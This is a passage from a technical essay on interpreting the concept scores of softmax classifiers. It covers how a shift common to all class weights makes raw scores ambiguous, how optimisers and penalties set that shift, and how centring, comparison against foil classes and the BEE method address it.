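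Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, altered only the class weights. They used linear probes, trained as new heads for a network whose other weights stay fixed. To score a heat map, they arranged pictures of different classes in a grid, computed the map for one class, and measured the share of positive contributions that fell on that class's picture. They constructed two probes that differ by a common shift. With layer-wise relevance propagation, one scored 65.7% and the other 11.9% for the class "bighorn", a wild sheep. A researcher who didn't know that the probes were equivalent might have concluded that only one of them relied on the sheep.

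The signs of the weights are also arbitrary, because adding the same constant to a feature's weight in every class leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows the effect on class activation maps, which multiply each of the network's last feature maps by its weight for the class and add up the results. Adding a constant to one feature's weight in every class brightens the heat map wherever that feature is active. Subtracting a large enough constant from every weight makes all of them negative, and because many of these methods set negative values to zero for display, regions that were bright disappear. The predictions of a softmax head therefore give no basis for the usual reading of concept scores, in which a positive weight is support for the class and a negative weight is evidence against it.

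### Where training leaves the average

Training ends at one particular set of weights. Splitting each class's weights into the average over all classes, w̄, and the class's deviation from that average helps show which one. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes only w̄ and leaves the predictions unchanged, so the predictions do not determine w̄·v_j, the part of concept j's score that all classes share.

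Softmax classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights of class k is

(p_k − y_k) x

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1 over the classes, and so do the y_k, so the gradients add up to zero. For the photograph in the running example, with "fire truck" as the correct class, the factors p_k − y_k are −0.156, 0.114 and 0.042. Plain gradient descent subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weights. It raises the weights of "fire truck" along x by exactly as much as it lowers those of the other two classes combined, and the average stays where it was.

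Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, prove this, with or without momentum, for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives it from a more general law. If adding the same constant to every parameter in a group leaves the loss unchanged, idealised training in infinitely small steps conserves the sum of those parameters.

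Such training therefore leaves the average class weight unchanged. If the head starts with random weights, the shared part of every concept score consists of random numbers drawn before training. A head that starts from the text embeddings of the class names, as in the work of Păduraru and colleagues, would instead keep whatever those embeddings have in common.

### Optimisers that move the average

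Many networks are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients have been. The gradients still add up to zero over the classes, but the updates generally do not, because each gradient is divided by a different number. This is clearest at Adam's first step, when the division leaves little more than the sign of each gradient. In the running example, both weights of "fire truck" go up by one step, and both weights of "peafowl" and "lobster" go down by one. The average over the classes therefore falls by a third of a step, even though the gradients add up to zero.

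Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that when there is no penalty on the weights, gradient descent with any of the usual forms of momentum keeps the average fixed. So do Shampoo and Muon, two newer methods that treat the weights as a matrix rather than one by one. Adam, RMSProp, AMSGrad, Adafactor, Lion and sign descent all change it. For methods that rescale each parameter separately, Kar gives the change in one entry of the average as minus the learning rate times the covariance, across the classes, between the accumulated gradient and the factor that rescales it.

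To check this, Kar trained a classifier with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred in the data, for 300 steps. The methods that should keep the average did so to within rounding error. Among the others, Lion moved the average by a distance of 0.36, Adam by 0.66 and sign descent by 1.4. The drift can continue as long as training does. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) points out that a higher learning rate makes each step's contribution larger and that a longer run lets more of them accumulate.

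Without a penalty on the weights, this drift affects neither the predictions nor what the rest of the network learns. The gradient that the head passes back to the encoder is a sum of the class weights, each multiplied by p_k − y_k. These factors add up to zero, so a vector common to all classes drops out of the sum. The loss and accuracy therefore do not show that the concept scores are moving. Kar lists a few ways the drift can matter, including limited numerical precision and extra terms in the loss. One such term is z-loss, which penalizes very large or very small softmax denominators. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) notes that removing the common part of the weights changes the z-loss but not the cross-entropy.

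### What a penalty on the weights does

Most training also penalises large weights. The cross-entropy is indifferent between shifted versions of a head but the penalty is not, so training settles on the version with the smallest penalty. For "road", the table gives scores of 7, 7 and 1. An L2 penalty, also known as ridge, adds up the squares of the weights. The sum of squares is smallest when one subtracts the mean, 5, which leaves 2, 2 and −4. An L1 penalty, or lasso, adds up the absolute values. That sum is smallest when one subtracts the median, 7, which leaves 0, 0 and −6. "Road" thus supports "fire truck" under one penalty and has no weight for it under the other, while the gaps between the classes, and with them the predictions, are the same. (An actual penalty would also shrink the gaps a little.)

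Friedman and colleagues prove the general result that, for each feature, the best amount to subtract is the mean of its weights over the classes under an L2 penalty, a median under an L1 penalty, and a value between the mean and a median under the elastic net, which mixes both penalties. With an even number of classes, any value between the two middle weights is a median, so an L1 penalty may leave some of the ambiguity.

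In an ordinary head, the penalty applies to the class weights and not to the concept scores. This makes no difference with L2, because if the class weights average to zero, their dot products with any concept vector, which are the concept scores, do too. It matters with L1, because the penalty sets the median of each entry of the class weights to zero, and a concept vector that combines several entries need not have a median score of zero. The L1 result carries over directly only in a bottleneck head, where each weight is already a concept score.

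This affects the sparse bottleneck heads that an L1 penalty produces. When a concept has a weight of zero for a class, a reader will probably assume that the concept is irrelevant to that class. But the zero may only mean that the class is at the median, as "fire truck" and "ambulance" are for "road". Motwani, Bacher and Molstad (2021) make the same point about genes in *Binned multinomial logistic regression for integrative cell type annotation*. They want to find the genes that help distinguish types of blood cell, and they reject the L1 penalty because one cannot tell from a single zero whether a gene affects the probabilities. They instead use a group penalty, which tends to set a gene's weights to zero in all classes at once, and a gene with no weight in any class is irrelevant to the model's predictions.

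Another convention fixes the weights of one baseline class at zero and estimates the rest relative to it. Li and Yao (2018), in *Fully Bayesian Logistic Regression with Hyper-LASSO Priors for High-dimensional Feature Selection*, object that the choice of baseline can change which features the model selects. They prefer to judge a feature by how much its weights vary across the classes, which stays the same when an equal amount is added to each of those weights.

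An L2 penalty is usually applied as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Kar shows that weight decay multiplies the average by 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, assuming the optimiser doesn't move the average in other ways. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the average takes about 69,000 steps to halve, so a short training run would leave most of the starting value in place.

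### How large the common part is in practice

Opazo (2026) measured the common part in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, which studies a different quantity that the common part distorts. The squared length of all the class weights together is exactly the sum of the squared length of the deviations and that of the common part. In ten probes trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the common part made up between 1.93% and 2.36% of the total, so the average class weight is about 14% to 15% as long as a typical class's weights. A vector of that size could easily swap two concepts with similar scores, but it would not normally reverse a ranking unless it happened to point along one of the concept vectors.

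Opazo also followed five ResNets trained from start to finish on the same photographs. At the beginning, the squared length of the weights was 1.103 to 1.118 times what it would have been without the common part. Independent random weights for ten classes would give a ratio of about 10/9, or 1.11, so the common part probably came from the random start. Weight decay then drove the ratio towards 1. With 1,000 classes, the same calculation gives a starting ratio of only 1.001, because random weights average out better over more classes.

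The common part is much larger in some heads trained with Adam. A language model ends in the same kind of layer as an image classifier, with one class for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In small language models with 125 to 760 million parameters, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average of the class weight vectors was 0.63 to 0.82 times as long as a typical one. When they trained the same models with Coupled Adam, a variant that rescales the updates of all tokens by the same factor, the figure dropped to between 0.01 and 0.03, so the optimiser caused the large common part. An image classifier trained with Adam may not drift as far, because image classes usually vary much less in frequency than tokens do. These language models also use the same weights to read tokens as to predict them, so their common part has some effect.

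In an ordinary image classifier trained with weight decay, the raw ranking of concepts may therefore be close to the ranking given by weights with an average of zero. But that depends on the optimiser, the penalty and the length of training, none of which appears in the explanation, and it does not make an average of zero the correct choice. When Opazo rewrote five of the trained CIFAR-10 classifiers using the baseline convention, which sets one class's weights to zero, the common part accounted for about half of the squared length.

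### Training with binary cross-entropy

One can also remove the freedom during training by replacing the softmax. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid function turns each logit into its own probability,

1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

and the probabilities of the different classes no longer have to add up to one. A higher logit always means a higher probability for that class, so adding the same amount to every logit changes every prediction. If the embeddings vary in every direction, only one set of weights can produce a given set of predictions. Zero also acquires a meaning, because moving an embedding in the direction of a concept makes the answer "yes" more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

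Gairola and colleagues trained probes with both losses on the same fixed networks and repeated the grid test. With layer-wise relevance propagation on ResNet-50 networks, binary cross-entropy raised the share of positive contributions on the correct picture for all four of these ways of training the network beneath the probe:

| Training of the network | Softmax cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
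|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

Accuracy changed little, by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points for three vision transformers, a newer type of image network. But the benefit depended on the heat-map method. In ordinary networks, Grad-CAM and gradient times input did not improve consistently, and one method for transformers gained as little as 0.4 points.

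Gairola and colleagues suspect that the freedom to shift spoils the maps of softmax probes, and the two equivalent probes show that it can. But a probe trained with binary cross-entropy differs from a softmax probe by more than a common shift. It learns a different task and makes different predictions, which may account for some of the improvement. The grid test also rewards maps for staying on the right picture, which is not quite the same as matching what the model computes.

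Oh and Noh keep the original softmax head to choose the class and train a second head with binary cross-entropy to produce the map. They tested the maps by covering the areas left dark and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. The new head reduced the average drop from 44.2% to 13.9% for plain class activation maps on bird photographs with a ResNet-50, and from 56.1% to 10.0% for Grad-CAM on car photographs with a VGG-16. They describe the gains as consistent apart from minor reversals, but for plain class activation maps on the car photographs with the VGG-16, the drop grew from 31.5% to 43.6%. On ImageNet, the new head located objects better in most comparisons and slightly worse with Grad-CAM on two of the three networks.

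A more basic problem with using two heads is that the softmax head makes the prediction, but the map is computed from the other head's weights. A user who asks why the classifier predicted "fire truck" gets well-defined scores, but for a different classifier. Training a single head with binary cross-entropy avoids this, but the classifier then makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class instead of choosing among the classes. Neither option explains the existing weights of a softmax classifier already in use.

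## Subtracting the average over classes

Anyone who can read the weights of a softmax classifier can remove the ambiguity without retraining it. Centring across classes subtracts from each concept score the average of that concept's scores over all K classes:

ŝ_kj = s_kj − (s_1j + s_2j + … + s_Kj) / K

In the fire-truck example, the averages are 5 for "road" and 3 for both "firefighter" and "water". The centred scores are:

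| Class | Road | Firefighter | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire truck | +2 | +3 | −2 |
| Ambulance | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Canoe | −4 | −2 | +4 |

"Firefighter" overtakes "road" as the top concept for "fire truck", because "road" supports "ambulance" just as much. The shifted weights had reversed the raw ranking, but subtracting their averages of −2, 3 and 9 gives the same table.

Subtracting the average cancels any common shift. If a shift adds a_j to every class's score for concept j, the average also rises by a_j, so the difference stays the same. Centring is itself a common shift, by minus the average, so it doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If a concept has the same score in every class, its centred scores are all zero. The centred scores of any concept add up to zero over the K classes, because the original scores add up to K times the average and centring subtracts the average K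 times.

When the concept activations vary in every direction, two heads with the same predictions can differ only by a shift common to all classes, so their centred scores are the same. If the scores are dot products, centring the class weights first gives the same result as centring the scores afterwards. But centring has to come before taking absolute values or discarding negative numbers, since neither operation can be undone.

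### The rule in DeepLIFT

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepLIFT, contains an early statement of the rule. DeepLIFT explains an output by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a chosen reference input. The researchers preferred to explain logits because probabilities saturate. In their example, an input of 100 raises a sigmoid output from 0.5 to almost 1 and gets a contribution of 0.5. If a second input is also 100, the output hardly changes, and each input gets only 0.25. Each input contributes 100 to the logit in both cases.

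An input can contribute to every logit and still have no effect on the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues show that an input with the same weight for every class cancels out of the softmax, and they subtract the average weight across classes so that such an input contributes zero. The later version of the method, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), subtracts the average contribution instead. The two versions give the same result in a linear head, because a contribution there is a weight times the input's difference from its reference.

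The 2016 paper also normalises weights for inputs that always add up to the same number. Each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, coded as a single 1 and three 0s. Adding a constant to all four weights and subtracting it from the bias therefore leaves the output unchanged, so the researchers subtract the average of the weights and correct the bias. Similarly, if the activations of "red", "white" and "yellow" always add up to 1, adding 5 to all three scores for "fire truck" and subtracting 5 from its bias changes no logit. Centring across classes does not remove this ambiguity, because the constant can be different for each class.

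### Centred logits and probabilities

The logarithm of a softmax probability is

log p_k = z_k − log(sum of exp(z_m) over all classes m)

The last term is the same for every class, so it disappears when one subtracts the average over classes from both sides:

z_k − average of all z_m = log p_k − average of all log p_m

The right-hand side is the centred log-ratio, which statisticians use for data made up of proportions, such as the shares of different bacteria in a sample. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of p_k to the geometric mean of all the probabilities.

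The logits for the picture of a fire truck on a wet road were 10.2, 8.2 and 2.9. Their average is 7.1, so the centred logit of "fire truck" is 3.1. The probabilities were 88.0%, 11.9% and 0.06%, and their geometric mean is about 4.0%. "Fire truck" is about 22 times as probable as this mean, and the natural logarithm of 22 is 3.1. The centred contributions of "road", "firefighter" and "water" are 2, 1.5 and −0.4, which also add up to 3.1.

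Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, prove the general correspondence and note that its ingredients were already well known. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a short proof of the other direction, that applying the softmax to the centred log-ratios returns the original probabilities. The centred logits and the probabilities therefore contain the same information.

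One can therefore measure a centred score without seeing the weights. If the activation of "firefighter" in the picture rises from 0.5 to 1, the log-ratio of "fire truck" rises from 3.1 to 4.6. This increase of 1.5 over half a unit gives a centred score of 3 per unit. For given concept activations, the centred scores depend only on the model's outputs, as implementation invariance requires. They still depend on how one chose the concepts and measured their activations.

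*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) derives the same formula for the softmax inside a language model's attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others. It also states that only the geometric mean cancels the softmax denominator. That claim is too strong, because subtracting the logit of a single class also cancels it, as does subtracting any weighted average of the logits whose weights are fixed and add up to one. The plain average is the only linear choice that treats all classes alike.

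### Classifiers that are not linear

Centring the weights requires one score for each concept and class, which a non-linear head does not have. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any classifier that outputs probabilities. It starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For a classifier, a feature's Shapley value is how much revealing that feature changes the expected prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

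Researchers usually do this separately for each class, but Noé and colleagues do it once, for the log-ratios of all classes together. In centred form, each feature gets one number per class, and these numbers add up to zero. Adding all the features' numbers to the log-ratios of the average prediction gives the log-ratios of the actual prediction. Noé and colleagues call a feature's share a Shapley composition, and prove that it is the only one that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total change, features with the same effect get the same share, and the explanation of a combination of models is the same combination of their explanations.

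For a linear head with independent concept activations, the share of concept j in class k works out as

ŝ_kj × (c_j − average of c_j)

This is the centred score times the difference between the activation and its usual value.

In one example, a non-linear classifier identifies an iris as one of three species from four measurements. For a versicolor flower, petal width and petal length had the largest overall effects, at 1.27 and 1.02, compared with 0.36 and 0.28 for the two sepal measurements. Petal length scored only about 0.01 in the direction of virginica, another species. A score of zero means that the ratio of a class's probability to the geometric mean of all the class probabilities stays the same. The probability itself can still change, so the low score does not establish the researchers' conclusion that petal length had little influence on the probability of virginica. For instance,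 if three classes are equally probable and a feature contributes +2, −2 and 0 to their scores, the probability of the third class falls from 33.3% to 11.7%.

The method also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the number of features. The researchers estimate the shares in a way that assumes the features are independent. To explain a classifier of small handwritten digits, they first reduced 64 pixels to six combined features. They describe their experiments as proofs of concept.

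### Centred heat maps

Tests on heat maps show what centring does in trained networks. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, score each position in a network's last feature map for a class, then distribute the score over the pixels that produced the activity there. They compared raw scores, centred scores, and centred scores with the negative ones set to zero. On 752 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, they measured how often the map's strongest point fell on the object, within a small margin, and what share of the map's positive values did:

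| Scores | VGG16: strongest point | VGG16: share of map | ResNet-50: strongest point | ResNet-50: share of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 90.6% | 49.0% | 91.8% | 50.7% |
| Centred | 92.0% | 40.4% | 95.8% | 43.9% |
| Centred, negatives set to zero | 92.5% | 56.1% | 95.3% | 57.6% |

Centring alone improved the strongest point but lowered the share of the map on the object by 7 to 9 percentage points. Kim, Han and Kwak attribute this drop to regions that count against the class, such as the dog in a map for "cat". Their measure is defined only on positive values, so these regions can lower it only indirectly, such as when a negative score multiplies negative pixel values. Setting negative scores to zero more than made up for the loss. The result is still invariant to a common shift because the centring comes first, but the contributions no longer add up to the centred logit, and the evidence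 against the class is lost.

Like the grid test of Gairola and colleagues, these measures give higher scores to maps concentrated on the object. Another measure, the correlation between the map's values and the fall in the logit when pixels are removed, barely changed. It ranged from 0.068 to 0.071 for VGG16 and from 0.075 to 0.082 for ResNet-50. This correlation uses the raw logit, so a common shift can change it too.

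Centring should also correct the maps from Lerma and Lucas's altered network, which tended to look the same for every class. They added the same activity from the top-left corner to every logit, so it cancels if one subtracts the average map before discarding negative values.

In an ordinary network, subtracting the average may change little. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) subtracts the average over the other classes from each class's score. With K classes, this multiplies every centred score by K/(K − 1), so the ranking is the same. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the resulting Grad-CAM maps were almost identical to the raw ones. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment with the same result in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*.

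Both papers attribute the similarity at least partly to dividing by 199. But dividing the sum of 199 maps by 199 gives their average, which is not small unless the maps cancel out. More likely, the average class weight was already close to zero. Eriksson and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't change the average apart from a slow decay. If the new head started from random weights, the average of the 200 class weights would be only about 7% as long as a typical class weight.

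Both teams also used nine networks to test the effect of slightly changing the pixels of ImageNet images in the direction each explanation indicated. In the repeat, following the raw or centred explanations raised the logit of the class, while following explanations that gave more weight to the most likely other classes raised its probability and the accuracy. Invariance to a common shift therefore does not ensure that an explanation is a good guide to what changes the prediction.

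### Dependence on the set of classes

The average depends on which classes the designers included. Suppose they add four more kinds of boat with the same weights as "canoe". The average for "road" falls from 5 to 2.71, and the average for "firefighter" falls from 3 to 1.86. The centred scores for "fire truck" become 4.29 for "road" and 4.14 for "firefighter", so "road" ranks first again. Adding four copies of "ambulance" instead would give "fire truck" centred scores of 0.86 for "road" and 3.57 for "firefighter".

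The ranking can change even if the probability of "fire truck" stays the same for every image. Suppose the designers split "canoe" into five kinds of boat, and give each the weights of "canoe" and its bias minus log 5 (about 1.61). The five classes together then have the same probability that "canoe" had, and "fire truck" keeps its 88.0%. But "road" still overtakes "firefighter", because centring counts each kind of boat as a full class. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the average over its classes is weighted towards the features the classifier uses to recognise dogs.

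Grouping the classes can reduce this dependence. Yamada and colleagues' method takes a tree of classes and compares the average log probability of each branch with that of its neighbours. In the example, a tree could first separate emergency vehicles from boats, and then fire trucks from ambulances. Up to a scale factor shared by all concepts, comparing emergency vehicles with boats gives 6 for "road", 3 for "firefighter" and −6 for "water", however many copies of "canoe" there are. Comparing fire trucks with ambulances gives 0, 4 and 0.

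The analyst then also has to choose a tree. ImageNet comes with a hierarchy of word meanings, while Noé and colleagues built a tree for ten digits by clustering the classifier's predictions, and one of the resulting comparisons was 1 against 7 and 8. Someone interested in arithmetic might prefer to compare odd and even digits, although the classifier distinguishes digits only by shape. Yamada and colleagues tested their method mainly on bacteria and cell types, and left its use for analysing classifiers to future work.

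### Signs and shared evidence

A negative centred score means that the concept's score for the class is below the average over classes, which is not always evidence against the class. "Firefighter" has a centred score of −1 for "ambulance" because the high score of "fire truck" raises the average, but its raw score is still higher for "ambulance" (2) than for "canoe" (1). For a picture with activations of 0.4 for "road", 0.8 for "water" and 0 for "firefighter", the classifier gives "canoe" a probability of 84.6% and "ambulance" 7.7%. If the activation of "firefighter" rises to 0.2, the probability of "ambulance" rises to 8.2%.

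A positive centred score can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example with "fire truck", "peafowl" and "lobster", the scores of "feathers" were 0.2, 0.8 and −0.8. Their average is about 0.07, so the centred score for "fire truck" is +0.13. Yet moving the photograph's embedding towards "feathers" made "fire truck" less probable. The low score for "lobster" pulls the average down, although "lobster" has a probability of only 4.2% and hardly affects the probability of "fire truck". The main competing class is "peafowl", which has a higher score for "feathers" than "fire truck" does.

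Subtracting the average removes evidence that all the classes share. Without "canoe", the example has only the classes "fire truck" and "ambulance", and the centred scores for "fire truck" are 0 for "road", 2 for "firefighter" and 0 for "water". The zero for "road" is correct if the question is why the model chose "fire truck" over "ambulance", but a user might take it to mean that the model does not associate fire trucks with roads. Similarly, in a classifier that only distinguishes species of bird, "feathers" could have a score of zero for every species.

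### When to keep the raw scores

Centring is wrong for a head with independent sigmoid outputs, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the predictions. Suppose such a head has the classes "fire truck", "ambulance" and "bus", and "wheels" has a score of 3 for each. When the activation of "wheels" rises from 0 to 1, the probability of a class whose logit was 0 rises from 50% to 95.3%. Centring would give "wheels" a score of zero for every class, although it has a large effect on all three predictions. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* accordingly applies the subtraction only to softmax layers and explains sigmoid logits without it.

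The score in a sigmoid head is already a comparison between "yes" and "no". Wang and Wang prove that for two classes, the difference between the two softmax weights corresponds to the single weight of a sigmoid classifier. Centring a two-class softmax head gives weights of plus and minus half that difference, so the ranking is the same as in the sigmoid classifier.

Keeping raw scores can also make sense for softmax classifiers. Wang and Wang conclude that explanations of logits locate the object better, while explanations of probabilities better show what distinguishes the classes, and they recommend choosing according to the purpose. Someone who wants to know everything the model associates with fire trucks may prefer to see "road" ranked first, even if it also supports "ambulance".

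The raw scores of a softmax head do not reliably show whether the model associates a concept with every class. A concept's average score over the classes depends on the penalty, the optimiser and sometimes the random start, so a high raw score for "road" in every class would not show that the model had learned to associate all of them with roads.

Raw scores are more useful when something other than the softmax also uses the logits. For example, a photo library might sort its pictures by their "fire truck" logit. A shift common to all classes can differ from picture to picture, so it can change the order. The average over classes then affects what the user sees, and subtracting it would remove part of the explanation.

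## Comparing a class with particular other classes

Centring compares a class with the average class. One can also compare it with something else and still get scores that a common shift cannot change. The general form is

corrected score = s_kj − m_j

where m_j is some summary of concept j's scores over all the classes. A common shift adds the same amount t to each of those scores, so the corrected score stays the same only if the summary also rises by t.

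The average, the minimum, the median and the score of one other class, the foil, all pass this test. A weighted average passes if its weights add up to one and do not change under the shift, as with softmax probabilities. The largest absolute score fails. When the shift lowered each "road" score by 7, from 7, 7 and 1 to 0, 0 and −6, the largest absolute score fell by only 1, from 7 to 6.

In the fire-truck example, the scores of "road", "firefighter" and "water" were 7, 6 and 1 for "fire truck", 7, 2 and 1 for "ambulance", and 1, 1 and 7 for "canoe". The corrected scores for "fire truck" depend on what one subtracts:

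| Subtracted | Road | Firefighter | Water | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 3 | −2 | What sets a fire truck apart from the average class? |
| Minimum | 6 | 5 | 0 | How far is it above the class with the lowest score? |
| Median | 0 | 4 | 0 | How far is it from the middle class? |
| Score of "ambulance" | 0 | 4 | 0 | Why a fire truck and not an ambulance? |
| Score of "canoe" | 6 | 5 | −6 | Why a fire truck and not a canoe? |

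"Road" is the most important concept in two rows and irrelevant in two others. All five rows are correct, and the shifted weights produce the same five rows.

The minimum never gives a negative score, so it cannot show evidence against a class. "Water" gets 0 for "fire truck", although it strongly favours "canoe". The scores also depend on whichever class scores lowest. Suppose the designers add the class "camel", with scores of 1, 1 and −9. The scores for "fire truck" become 6, 5 and 10, and "water" becomes its top concept because camels are rarely photographed near water.

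The minimum, however, is unaffected by near-duplicate classes. Splitting "canoe" into five kinds of boat changed the centred ranking, but it does not change the lowest score for each concept. It does change the median, because with five boats among seven classes, the middle score belongs to a boat, and the median row becomes identical to the "canoe" row.

### The comparison inside a probability

A softmax probability already compares a class with all the others, because its logarithm is the logit z_k minus log(sum of exp(z_m) over all classes m). If the activation of concept j rises slightly, the logit changes at the rate s_kj. The term subtracted from it changes at the rate

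(sum of exp(z_m) × s_mj) / (sum of exp(z_m)) = p_1 s_1j + p_2 s_2j + … + p_K s_Kj

so log p_k changes at the rate

s_kj − (p_1 s_1j + p_2 s_2j + … + p_K s_Kj)

The summary here is an average over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, which change from image to image. When "fire truck" and "ambulance" each have a probability of 50%, the averages are 7, 4 and 1, and the scores for "fire truck" are 0, 2 and 0. When "fire truck" and "canoe" each have 50%, the averages are 4, 3.5 and 4, and the scores for "fire truck" are 3, 2.5 and −3. A picture of a vehicle on a dry road with no firefighter comes close to the first case, and a picture of a firefighter in the water comes close to the second.

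Wang and Wang use a variant that averages only over the other classes, again weighted by their probabilities. They prove that for gradient methods this amounts to explaining the probability itself. In a linear head, their score is the rate above divided by 1 − p_k. This divisor is the same for every concept, so the ranking does not change. The score is also the rate at which the log-odds of the class, log(p_k / (1 − p_k)), rise. For the fire truck on the wet road, the scores are 0.03, 4.00 and −0.03. They are almost the same as in the comparison with "ambulance" because that class has nearly all of the remaining probability.

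Weighting by probability corrects the sign of the "feathers" score for "fire truck", which centring got wrong. The weighted average of the three "feathers" scores is 0.227, so the score becomes −0.027 instead of +0.13. Splitting a class into near-duplicates also makes no difference if their probabilities add up to that of the original class.

The drawback is that the score no longer describes the class in general, and even for a single image it holds only for small changes. Suppose a picture has activations of 1 for "road", 0 for "firefighter" and 0.5 for "water". "Fire truck" and "ambulance" each have a probability of 48.8%, and the rate for "road" is only 0.15, because slightly less road would weaken the evidence for both classes about equally. But if the road disappears completely, "canoe" rises to 90.9% and "fire truck" drops to 4.5%.

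Wang and Wang illustrate the difference with a picture of a black-footed albatross that a network misclassified as a northern fulmar, giving "albatross" a probability of only 22.1%. They computed an ordinary and a weighted Grad-CAM map for "albatross" and blurred the regions that each map marked as evidence against that class. The probability of "albatross" fell below 5% with the ordinary map, because much of the evidence for an albatross is even stronger evidence for a fulmar. It rose to 83.5% with the weighted map.

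They then repeated the test on pictures of 200 bird species, using only the pictures for which the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. They kept the regions that counted in favour of this class and blurred the rest. On average, the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability rose from 29.0% to 40.6% with ordinary Grad-CAM maps and to 77.6% with weighted ones. Eriksson and colleagues obtained 46.1% and 75.9%, starting from 28.8%. The test favours the weighted maps because it measures success by a ratio of probabilities, whereas the ordinary maps explain a logit. Even so, it shows how wrong a user could be to read an ordinary map as the reason for the network's choice.

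A simpler option is to subtract only the score of the most likely other class. Wang and Wang object that this ignores all the remaining classes. One of their pictures had three plausible classes: groove-billed ani, fish crow and shiny cowbird. The bird's head supported both the ani and the cowbird, but the cowbird more. The weighted map for the ani showed this, but the simpler map did not, because it compared the ani only with the crow. For the two most likely classes, the simpler method also gives maps that are exact opposites, so the second map adds no information.

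### BEE and the minimum

Păduraru and colleagues use the minimum to find spurious correlations, which are concepts that influence a classifier although they are not part of what defines the class. *WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of the method, now called BEE. Its main advantage is that it does not need pictures on which the classifier fails. If firemen appear in every picture of a fire truck and in no other pictures, accuracy on held-out pictures looks fine, but the class weights still move towards "firemen".

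BEE trains the class weights with cross-entropy, starting from the text embeddings of the class names, and rescales each class's weights to length one after every update.

A captioning program describes the training images, and a keyword extractor picks phrases from the captions as candidate concepts. A language model and WordNet, a database of word meanings, then remove anything that names a class. From "bird sitting on a boat", for example, only "boat" remains. For ImageNet, the researchers filtered with WordNet alone, which left 368,170 phrases.

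BEE scores each remaining concept for a class by taking its dot product with the class weights and subtracting its lowest dot product with any class. It sorts each class's scores from highest to lowest, removes the zeros and smooths the curve. It then draws a straight line from the first point to the last and keeps the concepts before the point where the curve lies furthest below the line, which is where the scores level off. For "fire truck", the highest-ranked concepts are mostly phrases about firefighters, with scores of up to 0.34, followed by phrases such as "hydrant spraying" and "flames painted".

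On ImageNet, rescaling each class's weights to length one already removes the freedom to shift them. A shift that preserved these lengths would have to be perpendicular to the difference between any two classes' weights, and with 1,000 classes and an embedding of 768 numbers, there is normally no such direction. The raw scores are therefore fixed, but only by the requirement that the weights have length one, so a positive raw score still need not mean support. With only two classes, many shifts remain possible.

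The researchers say they subtract the minimum to find concepts specific to one class, but this does not ensure that the concepts are specific. In the example, "road" scores 6 for both "fire truck" and "ambulance". A blog post by the same team, bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness*, gives a formula that instead subtracts the largest score among the other classes. This formula is also invariant, and it picks out concepts specific to one class. For "fire truck" it gives 0, 4 and −6, which puts "firefighter" first instead of "road".

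The published lists cannot come from the formula in the blog post. Under that formula, a concept can have a positive score only for the class where it scores highest, but in the paper "markers" scores 0.36 for "ballpoint pen" and 0.34 for "eraser". A user of BEE should therefore read a high score as "more than for at least one other class", not "more than for every other class".

BEE also looks for concepts that count against a class. The main text bases their score on −w_k·t_j, which is not invariant on its own. With the original weights, the concept that counts most against "fire truck" would be "water", at −1, ahead of "firefighter" at −6 and "road" at −7. With the shifted weights, it would be "road", at 0, and "water" would come last. A proof in the appendix uses a different version, which subtracts the smallest of these negated scores over the classes. The result is the highest score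 of any class minus the score of class k, which a common shift does not affect. In the example, the values are 0, 0 and 6.

### What the experiments with BEE tested

In the peafowl experiment, one of three, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3% when firemen appeared. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, and the classifier labeled 37.2% of the pictures "American lobster". With a Mexican hairless dog in the lap of a man reading a newspaper, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0.9%, and the classifier labeled 36.6% of the pictures "crossword".

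The size of the effect depends on the pictures and the network. In a smaller check with 40 images from ChatGPT-4o, accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when the peafowl pictures also showed a firefighter, and every error was again "fire truck". On the original peafowl pictures with firemen, the accuracy of other ImageNet classifiers ranged from 4.6% for AlexNet, one of the oldest, to 99.7% for a very large vision transformer. A ResNet-50 got 30.1% with one set of published weights and 80.1% with a newer set.

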